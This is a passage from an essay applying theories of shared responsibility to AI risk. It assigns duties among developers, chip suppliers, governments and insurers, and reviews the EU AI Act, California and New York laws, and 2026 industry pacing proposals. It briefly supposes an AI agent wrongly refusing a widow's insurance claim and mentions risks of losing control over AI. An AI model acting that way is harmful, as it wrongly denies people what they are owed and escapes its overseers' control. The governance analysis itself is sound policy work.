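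Guljar cites the psychologists June Tangney and Ronda Dearing for the claim that guilt and shame often lead to denial and avoidance. But Tangney and Dearing mostly associate defensiveness with shame, which is a judgement on oneself, and they find that guilt about a particular act more often leads people to apologise or repair the harm. If they are right, telling E "You haven't paid your share" should work better than telling E "You are a greedy person".

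In 1982 the psychologist Philip Brickman and colleagues separated responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for solving it. They used this distinction to define four models of how people help others and cope with their own difficulties.

| | Responsible for the solution | Not responsible for the solution |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsible for the problem** | Moral model | Enlightenment model |
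| **Not responsible for the problem** | Compensatory model | Medical model |

Young's view of the shopper resembles the compensatory model, in which people are not to blame for a problem but must still do something about it. Brickman and colleagues expected people to become more competent when held responsible for solutions, whether or not they were also held responsible for the problem. This fits Young's approach, but the hypothesis was about people dealing with their own troubles. A person recovering from an illness has a strong interest in getting better, while E would be £800,000 richer if nothing happened.

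In a 1969 experiment by Merrill Carlsmith and Alan Gross, some participants believed that they were giving another person electric shocks, while others only sounded a buzzer. When asked to make phone calls for a campaign to save redwood trees, 75% of the first group agreed, compared with 25% of the second. This supports Smyth's view that guilt can motivate people. It also suggests that people can feel guilty without being blamed, since nobody had accused the participants of anything. But the participants had just pressed the switch themselves, so the harm was much easier to connect with their own actions than a flood or a housing shortage would be.

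Guilt about what one's group has done is a better comparison for shared harms. In 1998 Bertjan Doosje and colleagues described Dutch colonial history to Dutch participants. When the description included both good and bad aspects, participants who identified strongly with their country felt less guilt than those who identified weakly. Young feared this kind of defensiveness, and structural harms usually make it easy because the facts about them are mixed.

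Guilt may also lead people to support some remedies and not others. Aarti Iyer and colleagues reported in 2003 that white Americans' guilt about racial discrimination predicted support for policies that compensated black Americans, but not for other policies promoting equality. Sympathy predicted support for both. In 2006 Colin Leach and colleagues found that non-Aboriginal Australians' anger about their own group's advantages was a better predictor than guilt of their willingness to take political action. Both studies mainly measured what people said they felt and would support, so they cannot show that the emotion caused the support.

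The studies support both Smyth's claim that backward-looking emotions can move people to help and Young's claim that people who feel their group is under attack may resist. Anger and sympathy seem more useful than guilt when the remedy is political change, which is the kind Young wanted. People may also agree to pay more without being blamed, as players in the climate ultimatum game did even when they had received their positions at random.

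These findings are much harder to apply to firms and states. A company has no feelings, and an employee who feels guilty about buying from a dangerous factory may have no say in the budget. The company's lawyers may advise against apologizing because a court could treat an apology as an admission of fault. In a government, the ministers who broke a promise may have left office before anyone asks for the money. Laboratory participants also decide once, usually at little cost, whereas a flood bank needs money and maintenance for decades.

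Blame probably affects companies mainly through their customers, their staff and the threat of new laws. After Rana Plaza, bad publicity may have encouraged some brands to sign the Accord, but it may also have led some importers to buy less from Bangladesh, which did nothing to make the factories safer.

### Making contribution cost something

The rule for sharing the cost of a harm can also affect how much harm people do. Suppose a sixth landowner, F, has £1 million and is thinking of draining some land. This would earn F £150,000, but the village would need a higher bank, costing another £300,000. If all six pay for the extra height in proportion to their resources, F pays an eleventh of it, or about £27,000. F gains about £123,000, while the valley as a whole loses £150,000. F pays no more than a neighbour with the same wealth who drained nothing.

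If F had to pay for all of the extra height, F would not drain the land. Mixing the two rules can also deter F. If capacity is the only other ground, draining stops being profitable once contribution has a weight of about 45%. This is a reason to keep contribution in the formula even when everyone agrees that the contributors were not at fault.

The argument applies only to future choices. A higher charge cannot affect C's decision to dig ditches decades ago, when nobody knew what they would do. The landowners could therefore charge more only for drainage added after the first flood, much as Miller would count emissions only from about 1985 or 1990. They would also have to check for new ditches, because a higher charge gives people a reason to hide them.

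Refusing to pay should also carry a penalty because, as Barry and Ferracioli warned, people who expect to be forgiven have less reason to act now. If E could invest the £800,000 at 5%, E would gain £40,000 from each year of delay. The landowners could remove this advantage by charging interest, and could also make E pay for any flood damage that an earlier payment would have prevented.

This brings Young's approach closer to liability, but it avoids much of the difficulty that led her to reject the liability model for structural harms. To charge E for defaulting, the others only need to know what E owed and whether E paid on time, not how much of the water came from E's ditches. This is simple if E signed the agreement. If E never accepted the weights, E can dispute the debt, and the four will need a council or a court with the authority to decide it.

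## Assigning duties to reduce AI risk

The landowners know what they are trying to prevent because the village has already flooded, but worries about artificial intelligence are often about things that have not happened yet, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, or one that its operators can no longer control.

Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands*, describe remedial responsibility as covering harm that will arise unless someone acts now, as well as harm that has already arisen, so it can apply to AI risks that have not yet caused harm. The danger also seems serious enough to ask who should reduce it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, those who rated dangerous AI capabilities put the chance that these would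 cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5%, if companies and governments added no new safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates are opinions about events with no track record, but even a tenth of that chance would be reason enough to ask.

### Where the risk comes from

Young built her model for processes that are already harming people. An AI catastrophe has no victims yet, and one firm's wrongdoing might be enough to cause it. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new AI system can help people make weapons, and the developer releases it anyway. The liability model fits this case well because the developer acted voluntarily and with adequate knowledge, but a lawsuit would probably come after people had died.

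Other dangers have no obvious culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that people usually divide the risks into misuse, such as faking a video to disrupt politics, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. They add structural risk, which comes from the situation in which people develop and use AI. For example, AI might help one state track another's missiles and submarines. The second state might then fear that it could not strike back after an attack, and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. A war could start this way even if every AI system worked as intended and nobody misused one.

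Structural risk in this sense is close to structural harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations, changing one agent's behavior would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 shows how the categories overlap. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. It later turned out that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. So the crash was an accident with structural causes, and the engineers may also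 have been at fault.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that the category has vague boundaries if we reserve the term "structural risk" for risks whose structural causes are especially important. The word "structural" can also excuse people. Commenting on a forum post about existential risk, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. McKeown made a similar complaint about Young's account of the clothing trade. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies McKeown's types of structural injustice to AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, and classes the injustices it finds there as avoidable because powerful agents could change the practice but do not.

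Competition between developers is probably the clearest structural risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes countries and developers that value safety but expect to fall behind if they slow down, so they test less or release earlier than they would like. It adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change this outcome. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies also have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

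AI risk may be a structural injustice in Young's narrower sense. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) observe that the people who decide to take a risk with AI, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it can all be different. People without a say depend on those who decide, which puts them at risk of domination. Young's definition covers the threat of domination, so her model could apply before any catastrophe. This depends on how widely we read "domination", though, and a defender of the developers could reply that elected governments give people a say.

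### Data workers and everyone else

Young's model fits some present harms of AI much more easily. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eva Buddeberg draws on *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant of the people whose work AI depends on. Many of them are annotators, who prepare training data for AI systems. In East Africa and South-East Asia, annotators often work extremely long hours on very short contracts, under constant surveillance, for pay at or below subsistence level. Companies can easily move the work elsewhere because it needs little infrastructure.

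Buddeberg finds these conditions strikingly similar to those in the factories Young described. But she thinks AI companies deliberately hide this labour, so very few users know about it, whereas many people know about sweatshops. AI is also harder to avoid than cheap clothes, because an office worker may have to use whatever system their employer installs.

Other writers have applied Young's and McKeown's ideas to AI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that research on algorithmic fairness, which tries to stop software from treating groups unfairly, leaves out structural injustice. Lin and Chen (2022) use Young's model in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* to argue that many people besides software engineers are responsible for making AI fair. *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism* treats mining for AI hardware as an avoidable injustice and the exploitation of workers as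 a deliberate one, which means powerful agents can bear moral responsibility for both.

Buddeberg combines Young's ideas with those of the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that everyone shares responsibility for uncovering problems, discussing them and making sure that somebody is assigned to solve them. She extends this shared responsibility to physical threats, including military AI. As in the nuclear arms race, each side feels forced to acquire such systems because the other might use them.

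Young's argument for sharing responsibility with victims is weaker when extended to the public than to data workers. She included victims partly because they know what is wrong and know each other. Annotators can describe their working day and join a union, but the future victims of an engineered virus do not know that they will be victims. Members of the public can still press for safeguards, though they have no special knowledge of the danger.

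Buddeberg also argues that the duty to fight injustice does not depend solely or mainly on the chance of success, since collective action can at least keep injustices from growing. That seems a sound reply to people who give up because the companies are too powerful. But when there are several ways to reduce a risk, the chance that each will work should affect who does what.

### Five ways to divide the responsibility

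Persson, a philosopher, and Hedlund, a political scientist, take five principles from the climate change debate and ask what each would mean for guiding AI development.

- Effectiveness gives responsibility to whoever will achieve most with it. This favours large companies, rich states and international organisations, although a division that people find grossly unfair will not work in practice.
- Equality could mean giving everyone the same responsibility, or dividing it so that the risks and benefits of AI end up more equal. Persson and Hedlund think knowledge, money and power are too unequal for complete equality of responsibility.
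- Desert gives more responsibility to those who have done more to deserve it. Because they are interested in future harm, Persson and Hedlund replace harm already caused with the creation of risks and potential benefits.
- Need can give more responsibility to the people most vulnerable to AI, or less.
- Ability follows knowledge, money, control and political influence.

Under the principles of effectiveness, desert and ability, responsibility falls mostly on companies, governments and people who are already influential. Persson and Hedlund conclude that ability matters whichever principle we prefer, because nobody can have a duty to do something impossible. But ability can change, so if there are good reasons to give a group more responsibility, its members may have a duty to learn more, and others may have a duty to help them.

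Their other main finding is that responsibility has to come with influence. They imagine an organisation whose annual meeting makes the board responsible for its finances but forbids it to make financial decisions. They hesitate to excuse vulnerable people from responsibility, the way climate proposals often excuse poor countries, because people with no responsibility for AI could easily end up with no say in it.

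In practice, people often get responsibility without influence. OpenAI's chatbot displays the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", but users cannot change how often it makes mistakes. Persson and Hedlund could answer that they object to this too. They show that responsibility ought to bring influence, but something else would have to ensure that it does.

Persson and Hedlund also think that people who work with AI have a greater responsibility as professionals, because they create more of the risks and potential benefits. They leave open whether an AI engineer also has special duties as a consumer or a citizen. It would often be unreasonable to expect one programmer, who may see only one component, to foresee what a whole system will do to society, but a company or professional body can combine what its members know. The more we rely on engineers to foresee harm, the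 more they will also decide what counts as harm, and Persson and Hedlund note that knowledge of ethics or politics could be just as important as technical skill.

### What individual users owe

On Young's model, anyone who uses AI may share some responsibility for the processes behind it. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) warn against using this idea to judge people's private habits. Fans have criticised Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a music video. After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that being polite to AI wastes money and computing power, some people called on users to stop saying "thank you".

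Maitra and colleagues argue that willpower is a poor remedy when the product undermines it. For example, a chatbot that suggests another question after every answer encourages people to use more energy, however careful they mean to be. Drawing on research about climate change, they also argue that stories about personal responsibility tend to crowd out stories about political responsibility in public debate, so companies and governments face less pressure. They would rather see compensation for harm, product recalls, better design and new laws.

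They do not excuse users altogether, and accept that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information from AI. Their argument is also compatible with Young's model, which calls for collective action. An example would be students together pressing their university to ask its AI supplier about annotators' pay. The argument applies less to a large company, which can negotiate with its supplier and assign staff to check results.

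### Whom the experts hold responsible

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each risk. Developers of general-purpose models had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies had similar ratings for most. People affected by AI mostly had ratings of 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. Companies that supply computing power and data had comparatively low ratings, even though the other companies depend on them.

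It is hard to use these ratings to choose between grounds because the researchers' definition of responsibility combines an agent's capability to address the risk, its causal influence on the harm, and its obligation to lead the effort. The first two are grounds, but the obligation to lead is closer to the conclusion they are meant to support. So we cannot tell whether the experts gave suppliers low ratings because they thought suppliers contribute little to the harm or because they thought suppliers could do little about the risks.

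### A worked example with five agents

Suppose five agents have to run a programme to reduce AI risk that costs $1 billion a year. The leading developer trains the most capable models and sells access to them. A smaller developer publishes the weights of its models, the numbers a model runs on, so that anyone can download and alter them. A supplier makes chips and rents out computing power. The other two agents are the government of the country where they all operate and a large insurer that uses AI agents to settle claims.

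All the inputs in the table are invented and do not describe any real company. The government's benefit is the extra tax it collects because of AI, and the insurer's is what it saves.

| Measure | Leading developer | Smaller developer | Supplier | Government | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, by AI computing power used | 75% | 15% | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| Contribution, by AI computing power owned | 25% | 0% | 73% | 2% | 0% |
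| Benefit, by revenue, tax or savings | 30% | 1% | 55% | 9% | 5% |
| Benefit, by profit, tax or savings | 0% | 0% | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| Capacity, by staff able to test AI | 60% | 4% | 12% | 20% | 4% |
| Participation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The leading developer owns a third of the computing power it uses and rents the rest from the supplier. The smaller developer and the insurer rent all of theirs. The developers make no profit, because they spend their revenue on more computing power.

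The ranking of the five agents depends on the ground for assigning duties. The leading developer uses the most computing power, followed by the smaller developer, the insurer, the government and the supplier. The supplier has the highest revenue and the smaller developer the lowest. The government has the second-largest testing staff. Participation in Young's sense applies to all five but does not rank them.

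As in the valley, the bills also depend on how we measure each ground. Suppose we give contribution, benefit and capacity equal weight. If we measure by computing power used and revenue, the leading developer pays 55% of the cost and the supplier 22%. If we measure by computing power owned and profit, the leading developer pays 28% and the supplier 52%. The choice of measures alone changes the leading developer's bill by about $267 million a year.

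Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger. A weather forecasting model may use as much computing power as a model that can break into computer networks. The smaller developer accounts for only 15% of the computing power, but it cannot take its weights back once people have downloaded them, and some of those people may remove the safeguards. Its contribution to the risk of misuse could therefore be much larger than 15%. But published weights also let outside researchers look for faults, so a fair measure would have to subtract something for that benefit.

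### Matching the agents to tasks

Dividing $1 billion leaves open who will test a model and where a company should report a dangerous failure. The table shows one possible way to divide this work and the main reasons for it.

| Task | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing powerful models before release | The government, with access and money from the developers | It has authority and independence, and the developers create much of the risk |
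| Tracking very large training runs | The supplier | It knows who rents its chips, and it benefits most |
| Reporting incidents | All four companies | Each sees failures that the others miss |
| Safety research | The leading developer and the government | They have most of the skilled staff |
| Checking important decisions by AI agents | The insurer | It controls what the agents may do in its business |

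The capacity to test AI models includes independence as well as skilled staff. The leading developer employs 60% of the people able to test its models, but it earns money by releasing them, so outsiders would have reason to doubt its results if it did the testing itself. The Bangladesh Accord used independent engineers for the same reason. The government has only a fifth of the testing staff, so it might have to hire more people first, and the developers' fees could pay for them.

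Persson and Hedlund's point that ability can change also applies to the smaller developer. It has few testers, but it has to check its models before publishing the weights, because it cannot correct a mistake afterwards. The government could lend it testing tools rather than exempt it from checking.

The supplier's task is similar to that of the water company in the valley. It has not trained a dangerous model, but it has information that nobody else has. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking chips, components and users throughout the supply chain, and using licences and limits on computing power to stop dangerous training runs. The supplier has a stronger link to the harm than the water company because it takes part in the process and profits from it. But tracking would expose its customers' business plans, so the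 rules would have to limit how it could use the information.

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that developers' duties, such as evaluation and incident reporting, do not replace the authority of the companies that use their models. It distinguishes the authority to release a dangerous capability from the authority to approve a particular action inside a business, and discusses what proof must remain afterwards. For example, because a developer cannot know whether an AI agent has wrongly refused to pay a widow's claim, the insurer using the agent can require an employee to approve every refusal and can record the reasons.

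Buddeberg says that a human checker must understand how the system works, be able to weigh the moral and legal aspects of each decision, and have enough time to do it properly. If the insurer expects one employee to approve 400 refusals a day, it has assigned the task without allowing enough time for it.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) bases obligations of this kind on an agent's position in a social structure, without requiring a contract. This is close to Zheng's view of roles. The paper also says that people's prior responsibilities determine what others can later hold them responsible for. If the supplier had the task of tracking training runs and ignored a suspicious one, it would be easy to say what it did wrong, even if nobody could work out its causal share of the resulting harm.

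### Five tests of the grounds

The example gives some idea of how well each ground would work. The table compares causal share with benefit, capacity and participation on five tests.

| Test | Causal share | Benefit | Capacity | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it assign the whole remedy? | Not if contributors cannot pay or do the work | Covers the money, but not the tasks | Yes, as far as agents are able | No |
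| Can we measure it? | Only through a rough substitute | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the definition is clear |
| Does it work before harm occurs? | Only if it counts risk instead of harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it discourage risk? | Yes, if the measure tracks danger | A little | Not by itself | No |
| Can agents game it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less easily |

Assigning duties by causal share can leave part of the remedy undone, even though the percentages add up to 100. The smaller developer, with 15% of the computing power used, would owe $150 million a year despite making no profit. Counting by use also assigns no duty to the supplier, so nobody would track the training runs. The shortfall would be far larger after a catastrophe. Even if the leading developer had revenue of $30 billion a year, it could not pay for damage of more than $100 billion, and no payment would help the dead. Assigning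 duties by capacity does better because it starts with what has to be done and gives each task to someone who can do it. It still leaves a shortfall if nobody can do a task, for example if no one yet knows how to test a new kind of model reliably.

In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) treat causation as a threshold, so an agent needs only to be one of the causes of an event, not the most important one. They suggest the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, which can identify who meets that threshold but, as with the landowners, not how much each should contribute. We can look up revenue and count staff, but it is harder to estimate how much of the insurer's savings came from AI or to quantify a government's authority.

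Using the Shapley value before a catastrophe would require guessing the loss and each agent's part in it. Persson and Hedlund's version of desert avoids this by counting the risks that agents create. This makes contribution usable in advance, but people would then have to argue about forecasts instead of causes. Benefit, capacity and participation don't require a forecast, because an agent already has its revenue, staff and place in the process.

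Assigning duties by causal share has an advantage over assigning them by capacity, because a charge for creating risk could deter developers, as it would deter landowner F from draining. A charge on computing power would only encourage developers to use less of it, and a model that uses little computing power can still be dangerous.

The economic analysis of accidents suggests a way to combine capacity with liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as placing liability on the party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can reduce the harm, exempting one encourages it to invest too little in doing so. At present, an employee who approves an AI system's final step may be liable, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. Under the economic approach, duties go to the agents able to carry them out,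 and the risk of paying for a failure gives those agents a reason to act. A supplier that has trained no model itself would then have an incentive to track training runs properly.

A developer can reduce its bill by gaming the measure used to set it. If bills follow computing power used, it can split a training run among several companies or move it abroad. If they follow profit, it can spend its profits on more chips. Capacity is a worse measure in this respect, because it can penalise developers for building the capacity we want more of. Suppose the leading developer employs 300 of the 500 people who can test AI systems, and dismisses 150 of them. Its share of the testing staff falls from 60% to 43%. If the whole $1 billion were divided by that measure, its bill would fall by about $171 million a year, and it would also save 150 salaries. Measuring capacity by total wealth would remove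 this incentive. Participation is harder to game, since an agent would have to leave the industry, but agents can exploit it by saying that everyone is responsible.

Assigning duties by causal share is therefore useful mainly for discouraging risky choices. It is a poor way to decide who should test models or track chips. Assigning duties by benefit seems most useful for raising money, particularly from a supplier that earns a lot and would otherwise pay little.

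### When a rival would have built it anyway

The leading developer might say that its contribution is zero because a rival would have built a similar system a few months later. This could be correct under the but-for test. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective seems to support the developer, since it starts from the idea that changing one agent may change little.

But by the same test, none of the five landowners is responsible for the flood they caused together, and under the NESS test the developer is still one of the causes. The risk might also have been different without the developer, since a leader can set the pace for everyone else, and the months before a rival catches up could be used to prepare safeguards.

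Even if the developer is right, its reply affects only one ground for assigning it duties. It still has the revenue, the staff and the models that outsiders need to test. On Zheng's view, it also remains part of the process, as Ruth does even though another buyer could replace her.

The reply has more force against particular demands. If a careful developer stopped work alone, a careless one might take the lead, and the risk could rise. Part of the remedy may achieve nothing, as with three-fifths of a flood bank. The developer could reasonably refuse to stop on these grounds, but it could not reasonably refuse to report incidents or share its safety research, since these help whatever its rivals do. It also has a reason to seek a rule that binds everyone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its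 adversaries did so first. An opposing government could say the same, so each needs a way to check that the other is holding back.

The surveyed experts seemed to think that such efforts can reduce the danger from competition. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6% if nothing new is done, and at about 7% if organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce risk. The researchers deliberately kept the second scenario vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different measures.

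### More control for those who create the risk

Persson and Hedlund warn that giving the most able agents more responsibility could give more influence to those who already have a lot. The leading developer might help write the tests because it understands the models best, and the supplier might decide which customers look suspicious. The experts ranked the concentration of power among the five most severe AI risks and estimated that it would still have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe after pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. A remedy that strengthened the same few companies could reduce other risks while increasing this one.

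A plan to check AI systems through cloud platforms, app stores, payment systems and insurers has the same difficulty. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) acknowledges that the owners of these choke points would in effect verify everyone else, and leaves open who would govern them.

Much of the difficulty goes away if we separate doing the work from deciding what counts as success. Persson and Hedlund say that responsibility should bring a corresponding degree of influence, which need not mean influence over everything. A developer that must give testers access to its model needs engineers, money and a secure room, but not a say in setting the pass mark. A computing supplier could report large training runs to the government without being able to cancel them. This separation works less well for safety research, where the people who do the work also choose many of the questions, so the government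 would need to fund some research that the developer does not control.

The people at risk should also have a say. One of the surveyed experts thought assigning them responsibility "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability", while Persson and Hedlund think it could give them influence. Giving people a right to take part, but no duty, can address both concerns. Annotators, patients and policyholders could have seats on the body that sets the tests, as unions did on the Accord's steering committee. They would face no criticism if they were too busy to attend. Companies might still use their absence as an excuse to ignore them, so the body would need money to pay people for their time.

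## The grounds used in AI laws and proposals

Governments have assigned some duties to reduce AI risk, and in 2026 AI companies and their employees proposed more. The drafters rarely explain why they chose one party over another. But each law has a trigger, a test that determines who must comply, and what it measures usually indicates the ground for the duty. A test based on computing power implies that the duty follows from contribution to risk, and one based on money suggests capacity or benefit.

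### How the EU chose its duty-bearers

Hedlund (2022), in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, studied documents that EU institutions produced between 2016 and April 2021, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law on AI. Hedlund looked for contribution, benefit and position as grounds for responsibility. Contribution and benefit have much the same sense as in the climate debate. Position means having the power, knowledge or other resources to act, and is close to capacity.

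Of the three grounds, position best fits the European Commission's reasoning. Its 2020 white paper said that each obligation should go to whoever is "best placed" to deal with the risk, and gave developers as the example for the design stage. Hedlund points out that the other two grounds often apply to the same people, since technical experts helped create the risks and may gain from the technology.

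A duty of this kind also gives influence to the people who bear it. The EU's expert group recommended "ethics by design", which means building ethical norms into AI systems. Designers who have to do this also help decide which values to build in, and most designers are men. Hedlund would therefore like a public discussion of those values. Industry also had the largest presence in the expert group.

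The documents repeatedly said that safety rules must not hold back innovation, and the Commission presented ethical AI as something Europe could use to lead the world market. Hedlund concludes that competition was the main aim and responsibility was a means to it. Having to manage risks could make a company less competitive, but the Commission did not explain which should take priority. Hedlund mentions one proposal for easing this conflict. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand suggest insuring innovators against some of the risks of their products, because people who fear being held liable for a fault have less reason to look for it.

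In December 2018 the expert group's draft guidelines raised concerns about AI that could improve itself in the distant future. The final version, four months later, said that some people had such concerns and many others thought them unrealistic. The law proposed in 2021 did not discuss the subject. Hedlund thinks the stakes are too high to ignore even a very unlikely disaster, and suggests two possible explanations for the omission. Politicians prefer problems they can deal with during their term of office, and industry representatives may prefer problems with a technical solution.

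Assigning each risk to whoever is best placed to deal with it could not have prevented this, because that rule only helps with risks that are already on the list.

### The EU AI Act

The law the EU adopted in 2024 went further than the proposal Hedlund studied. It has a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and gives the heaviest duties to companies whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The company then has two weeks to notify the Commission.

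Computing power is only evidence here. A company can argue that its model lacks dangerous capabilities even if it exceeds the threshold, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as how many businesses use it. The underlying ground for responsibility is therefore contribution to risk. This avoids part of the problem with the weather forecasting model, which may use a lot of computing power without being dangerous.

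Companies with such models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet the duties. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. With this list, the EU returned to a version of a concern it had earlier dropped.

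Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company's size affects the maximum fine much more than it affects the company's duties. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, but it has the same list of duties as a much smaller rival. The Code does give small companies simpler ways to comply.

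### Computing power and revenue in California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models. These laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

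Further duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

The revenue test measures capacity more than benefit. It counts all of the corporate group's sales, including those unrelated to AI, whereas a test of benefit would count only what the group earned from its models. In effect, California uses contribution to risk to decide who has duties, and capacity to limit how much each must do.

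Suppose a start-up with revenue of $200 million trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes the weights. The EU presumes that the start-up has the full set of duties, while California does not require it to have a safety framework, even though the model would be just as dangerous if a richer company had trained it. Revenue is also a poor measure of what an AI start-up can afford, because it may raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells much. This weakens the usual defence of an exemption, which is that paperwork could crush a young company.

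New York's legislature originally had a better test for this case. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, the most capable ones, so a start-up could not have escaped by having few customers. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's revenue test instead. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, a shorter deadline than California's.

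Neither state's penalties are likely to deter a large company. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.01% of a year's revenue.

None of these laws requires companies to pay for safety research that everyone could use. The best-known joint effort to fund such research is the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2023 with several philanthropists. Its initial funding was a little over $10 million, about a tenth of what a single developer had to spend on training to meet New York's original test. The announcement gave only a combined total for all the donors, so it doesn't show whether the companies divided their part by revenue, by computing power or equally.

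### Proposals from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures at its launch, and the letter's own page lists 1,171. The letter warns that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing this progress, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

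The letter appeals to capacity. It argues that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so it turns to a government that could bring them together. This resembles the duty to organise, except that the signatories ask someone else to do the organising. The signatories also include people with a lot of control over the pace of AI, such as the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a comment that companies should start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. That seems right, since the letter's argument doesn't rule out competitors starting to talk.

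Anthropic's chief executive made more specific proposals that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of AI development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

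*AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), an investor's newsletter, describes how the rest of the proposal would work. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. The evaluators would resemble the officials who supervise banks from inside. Amodei had earlier considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, but he now prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer.

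A capability threshold tracks contribution to risk more closely than a count of operations does, but it needs an agency that can measure capabilities reliably, which is harder than measuring computing power. Amodei would keep the liability model alongside these duties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes a passage saying that companies should answer for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault", even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees but adds that liability alone is not enough. Courts would therefore still face the difficulty of dividing blame by causal share in any lawsuit over a harm with several causes.

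On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Their post, *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026), presents the limits as a way to preserve people's freedom and control. It suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

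This trigger is also meant to track contribution to risk, and the duty would fall on every company at the frontier. Perplexity may not capture all of the danger, since better tools can make a model more dangerous without improving its predictions. Constantin notes that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Parekh observes that Amodei wants Congress to legislate and an agency to enforce the law, while OpenAI names no enforcer.

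The table compares the instruments by the ground that each one seems to use.

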